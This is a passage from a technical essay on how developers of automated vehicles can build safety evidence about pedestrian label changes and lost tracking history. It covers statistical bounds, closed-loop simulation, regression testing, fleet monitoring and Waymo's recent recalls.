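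Testing every combination of three alternative labels, 13 durations and 20 starting frames takes 780 runs per encounter. A hundred encounters take 78,000 runs, which is a thorough search for failures but covers only those hundred encounters. The share of runs that fail isn't an estimate of how often the vehicle will fail on the road, because the tester chose the label changes.

A test that changes only the label is also too easy, because in a real label change the box may move or change size. The tester should therefore copy some complete label changes, including boxes and scores, from recordings in which they happened naturally.

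The developer should test each forced label change twice, once with the normal software and once with a version that discards the person's history at the change. Suppose the vehicle yields in 298 of 300 simulated encounters with history kept and in 240 with it discarded. Keeping history prevents a failure in about one encounter in five, so the safety case depends heavily on the claim that the software keeps it. If the counts were 298 and 297, something else would be protecting the pedestrian, perhaps a cautious rule for unknown objects, and the developer would need evidence for that instead.

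Replaying a recording is enough to show whether a track kept its velocity, but showing whether the vehicle would have yielded safely takes closed-loop simulation. The other traffic in a recording doesn't react when the automated vehicle brakes or swerves, as Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) points out. Salay and colleagues propose randomly injecting perception errors into randomly drawn hazardous scenarios and counting the crashes.

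A developer could base its pass mark on Waymo's collision-avoidance tests, which compare the system with a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the conflict. The tests assess whether a collision occurs and how severe it is. Waymo grades scenarios in groups, so a good result in one scenario can offset a bad one in another. A developer should put encounters with forced label changes in a separate group, so that good results elsewhere can't offset failures in these encounters. It should also report unnecessary stops.

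### How many encounters are enough

The developer first has to define a hazardous history loss and keep to the definition. One possible definition is any loss that leaves fewer than ten usable positions when braking must begin, since ten positions give a standard error of 0.22 metres per second under the earlier assumptions.

Suppose the system has no hazardous history loss in n independent encounters. If the true probability per encounter is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

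p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

For n = 3,000, the bound is 0.1 percent, or one loss in a thousand encounters. The true rate may be far lower, but 3,000 encounters without a loss don't show that it is. One loss in the sample raises the bound to 0.16 percent, and two raise it to 0.21 percent.

A safety case has to count encounters rather than frames. Three thousand frames might come from only 150 people, each in view for 20 frames. Whatever causes the detector to make an error on one of them, such as a long coat or a bicycle beside them, is usually still there in the next frame. Salay and colleagues make this distinction for position errors. Errors caused by rain may be independent from frame to frame, but errors caused by a car's reflective surface recur for as long as the car is in view.

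A standard correction for such grouping is

effective sample = total frames ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of frames per encounter and ρ is the correlation between errors in two frames of the same encounter. With ρ = 0.3, the 3,000 frames are worth about 450 independent ones, and a clean result gives a bound of 0.67 percent per frame instead of 0.1. With ρ = 1 they are worth 150, and the bound is 2 percent.

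Encounters can be correlated too. If the 3,000 crossings come from 100 evenings at the same few intersections, with 30 crossings per evening and a correlation of 0.1 between crossings on the same evening, they provide about as much evidence as 770 independent crossings. Simulated variations of one recording are even more closely correlated.

A large set of encounters can still contain too few with rare kinds of people. If 30 of the 3,000 encounters involve someone pushing a bicycle, and the system passes them all, the upper bound on its failure rate for that group is still 9.5 percent. A system that lost the history of one such person in twenty would have a 21 percent chance of passing all 30. The developer needs a separate sample for this group, but collecting it through ordinary driving may be impractical. At two crossings an hour, with one in a hundred involving a person pushing a bicycle,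 3,000 examples would take 150,000 hours. Staged crossings and simulation have to supply most of them, with enough natural recordings to check that the artificial ones are realistic.

Dividing the data loosens the bound for each group. Four distance bands, three lighting levels and three levels of occlusion make 36 combinations. If the 3,000 encounters were spread evenly, each combination would have about 83, which gives a bound of 3.5 percent. The developer should use the hazard analysis to choose a few combinations for large samples. With ten such groups, the chance that at least one 95 percent bound is wrong could be as high as 40 percent. To be 95 percent confident that all ten bounds hold at 0.1 percent, the developer would need about 5,300 clean encounters per group instead of 3,000.

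### From encounters to hours

Acceptance criteria for a vehicle are often rates per hour. Salay and colleagues convert a misperception rate into such a rate by multiplying it by exposure and crash rate.

| Factor | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Crossings that require the vehicle to yield | 2 per hour | Assumed; the developer would count them in the ODD |
| Hazardous history loss per crossing | At most 0.1% | None in 3,000 independent encounters |
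| Collision after such a loss | At most 1% | None in 300 independent closed-loop encounters with a forced loss |
| Collisions from this hazard | At most 0.00002 per hour | Product |

Multiplying the two bounds gives at most one collision in 50,000 hours. Each bound has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, so the product holds with at least 90 percent confidence. The last step also depends on how well the simulation matches real driving. If real losses happen closer to the vehicle than those forced in simulation, more than 1 percent of them could end in a collision.

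If one in ten of these collisions killed the pedestrian, the limit would be one death in 500,000 hours. That is 20 times the European Union's indicative criterion of one death in ten million hours for the whole system. With the other factors unchanged, the developer would need 60,000 clean encounters to bring the limit down to the criterion, and 600,000 to bring it down to a tenth of the criterion.

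Few developers could annotate that many by hand. It may be easier to improve the bound on collisions, because a simulator can produce thousands of forced losses overnight. If the planner stayed safe in 3,000 of them instead of 300, the hourly limit would fall tenfold.

### Regression tests after a model update

Retraining a detector can change which objects it confuses, but the safety argument can stay the same. In Salay and colleagues' template, a new component directly affects only the claims about error rates in single frames, so the developer rechecks those. Label stability also depends on the order of the misclassified frames, so the developer should recount the hazardous history losses on the stored encounters after every detector update. The developer should also rerun the forced label changes if the tracker changes, and the closed-loop tests if the planner changes.

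A safety case should compare the old and new versions on the same recordings, encounter by encounter. Suppose the old version loses a person's history in 12 of 3,000 encounters and the new one in 9. The new version may have fixed ten of the old failures and introduced seven others. If the two versions were equally reliable, a split at least this uneven would occur 63 percent of the time, so the lower total is little evidence of improvement. An engineer still has to examine the seven new failures, because one may be of a kind that the old version never had.

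Developers who fix failures found in the test recordings gradually fit the software to those recordings. A result with no failures on them then no longer supports the 3 ÷ n bound. Developers need to withhold some encounters from the engineers and replace those encounters from time to time.

Favarò and colleagues describe a similar practice for the vehicle as a whole. Waymo checks whether predicted collision performance has worsened between releases, and its reviewers also see a set of frequently measured indicators that aren't formal criteria. New measures are usually included for information only, and some later become part of the formal process. The rate of hazardous history loss could also be reported for information at first, before anyone knows what target is reasonable.

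### What the fleet can reveal

Waymo controls risk after approval by releasing software gradually and limiting how many miles it may drive. A phased release also tests the claims about labels, if the vehicles record each time the software loses a person's history. Suppose 100 vehicles with new software drive ten hours a day and each meets two crossing pedestrians an hour, or 2,000 a day across the fleet. Suppose also that the update has raised the rate of lost histories from one in 10,000 encounters to one in 1,000. The fleet would then average two losses a day, up from one every five days with the old software.

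Over two days, the fleet would have an average of 0.4 losses at the old rate and 4 at the new one. If the developer stopped the release at three losses, it would catch the fault within those two days 76 percent of the time, with a false alarm rate of 0.8 percent. If one loss in a hundred led to a collision, the first collision at the new rate would happen after 50 days on average.

A runtime monitor counts losses on the road, so the developer should measure what share of known losses it detects. If it detects 80 percent, 3,000 encounters without an alarm support an upper bound of 0.125 percent on the loss rate, instead of 0.1 percent. The monitor should record the software version, the labels before and after each change, the distance, and the age of the usable history.

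Waymo also uses an AI system, the Critic, to find undesirable driving in road and simulation data. If the driving software loses a pedestrian's tracking history but the driving is unaffected because the pedestrian happened to stop, the Critic might not flag it. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the same underlying model powers the driving software, the simulator and the Critic, so the three could share a weakness. If the model confuses people pushing bicycles with vehicles, the Critic may not detect that the driving software did so. A reviewer should ask for a sample of the data that has been checked by people or an unrelated model.

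Waymo's recent recalls show why a developer has to check a fix in service. Its vehicles had passed stopped school buses, and the company said it had corrected the software on every affected vehicle by mid-November 2025. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents under review happened after that. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to determine the causes and whether the fix was adequate. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that later that month Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles for entering closed freeway lanes and failing to stay stopped for police hand signals.

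Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes a case in Austin in which the car stopped and sent a remote worker a query about whether the object was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Without a record of that exchange, an engineer might have assumed that the car failed to recognise the bus, and retrained a detector that wasn't the immediate cause.

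### A weak item of evidence and a strong one

The table sets two possible entries in a safety case side by side. The figures are invented.

| | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|
| **Result** | The detector's mean average precision is 0.85 on 50,000 frames | The released software had no hazardous history loss in 3,000 independent crossings, 600 of them by people pushing bicycles |
| **System tested** | Detector alone | Detector, tracker and path predictor together |
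| **Link to the hazard** | None stated | At most 0.1% per crossing, and 0.5% for people with bicycles |
| **Effect of frame order** | Ignored | Included |

Average precision is still useful for choosing between detectors and noticing a failed training run. But in an average over ten classes, the score for pedestrians could fall from 0.90 to 0.70 and lower the mean by only 0.02. Madala similarly points out in the UL Solutions interview that 95 percent accuracy for pedestrians doesn't apply to every kind of pedestrian. If 1 percent of pedestrians push bicycles, a detector could mislabel all of them, label 96 percent of the rest correctly and still score 95 percent.

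Madala's first test of a metric is whether it helps to show that the vehicle will meet its acceptance criteria, and he regards the link between the two as an open problem. A reviewer of the weak item should therefore ask:

- What is the score for pedestrians, and for those pushing bicycles, at the distance where braking must begin?
- How are the errors distributed over time?
- What does this vehicle's tracker do with them?
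- Which claim would fail if the score were 0.75 instead?

If the developer can't answer the last question, the figure isn't supporting any claim.

The reviewer should question the strong item just as closely, asking who chose the 3,000 crossings, whether engineers had used any of them for development, how many the testers excluded, and whether they defined a hazardous loss beforehand. The reviewer should also ask how many of the crossings contained a label change. If only 40 did, the developer has shown that losses are rare with this detector, but has hardly tested retention. With no losses in 40 label changes, the upper bound on the loss rate is 7 percent per change. An update that made label changes ten times as common could then make the claim false without any fault in the tracker. Tests with forced label changes provide the missing evidence on retention.

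It helps if the reviewer didn't produce the evidence. At Waymo, the people who write the safety case are independent of those who run the tests. The test owners check that the descriptions are accurate, and another internal reviewer looks for bias.

### Whether crash statistics make this evidence unnecessary

A developer with a large fleet could object that this detail is unnecessary because people care whether a vehicle hits them, not how often its labels change, and the rest of the system may compensate for unstable labels. Waymo has strong crash figures. Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*, reports that over more than 170 million driverless miles, its vehicles had 82 to 92 percent fewer crashes, depending on the type, than an average human driver would over the same distance. According to Republic World's *Waymo To Defend Self-Driving Safety Record, Warn on China* (2026), the company's safety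 chief testified to the US Senate that an independent audit had recently covered its safety efforts.

These are the company's own figures, but they are relevant evidence that no count of label changes could replace. If unstable labels were causing many injuries, the totals would probably show it. The statistics are much weaker for rare and severe hazards. Hammod gives a US average of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles in 2016. At that rate, 170 million miles would produce about two deaths. Even if a fleet had no deaths over that distance, the upper bound on its death rate would be 1.8 per 100 million miles, which is above the human average. Deaths of people pushing bicycles are a small part of the total, so crash data provide almost no evidence about them.

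The figures also combine many software versions, but a safety case has to justify the next version before it has driven any public miles. Crash statistics also omit dangerous acts that don't lead to a crash. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, Waymo's recall filing on the school buses reported no collisions, yet in one case a car drove on while a student was crossing the street.

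Favarò and colleagues call the choice between aggregate statistics and evidence about single events a false one, and Waymo uses both. In *Safe to Deploy* (2025), Waymo uses acceptance criteria to predict whether a release will be safe, then tests the prediction with data from the road. A good crash record is a reason to accept wider margins of error in the component evidence for an unchanged system in a familiar city, but not to omit that evidence after replacing the detector. Waymo left its numerical targets out of the published criteria, so they don't establish how much component evidence is enough.

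### Driving models with no labels to report

Some driving systems have no separate detector. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as developers of end-to-end networks, which turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. Waymo says such systems don't meet its safety standard on their own. Waymo has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and Axios considers the debate unsettled.

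Large learned models can still output labels. Waymo's model passes learned numerical representations between its parts and is trained end to end, but it also outputs objects and their attributes, which the company uses to validate the driving. A developer can measure label stability on that output. But the planner may rely mainly on the learned representations, so a stable object list wouldn't prove that the planned path was stable.

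Waymo's vehicles also have a separate validation layer that checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic laws. A reviewer should find out where this layer gets its object tracks. If it uses tracks that lost their history when a label changed, it may treat a walking pedestrian as standing still and approve a path that would hit them.

For a network that outputs only a path, the developer can test the hazard itself. One test uses pairs of simulated crossings in which the person moves identically but has a bicycle in only one, and measures how much later the vehicle brakes in one than in the other. Another shortens the sensor history available to the network from two seconds to 0.1 seconds. If the planned path never changes, the network isn't using past movement, even if its architecture allows it to. These tests cover the retention and planning claims without using labels. They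 are less helpful for finding the cause of a problem, so the developer will need more of them to cover the same range of conditions.

### Targets that reward stubborn labels

A target for label stability can make a system worse, because a tracker can always meet it by never changing an object's first label. The table compares three designs on the earlier example, in which a pedestrian is in view for two seconds and the label changes six times. The last column is for a cyclist who gets off and walks, assuming the detector's output changes immediately.

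| Design | Label changes | Longest wrong label | History losses | Delay in relabelling the cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest label, history discarded at each change | 6 | 0.3 s | 6 | None |
| First label kept | 0 | 0 s if the first label is right, 2.0 s if it is wrong | 0 | Never relabelled |
| Newest label, history kept | 6 | 0.3 s | 0 | None |

A target based only on label changes would select the second design and reject the third, which keeps the pedestrian's full history and never has a wrong label for long. The firm limit should therefore apply to hazardous history losses. The developer should still measure label changes, because the path predictor and planner use the label to choose goals and safety margins even when the history is kept. The report should include label changes, the longest run of a wrong label before the braking deadline, and the delay in updating the label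 after a real change, so that an improvement in one can't hide a decline in another.
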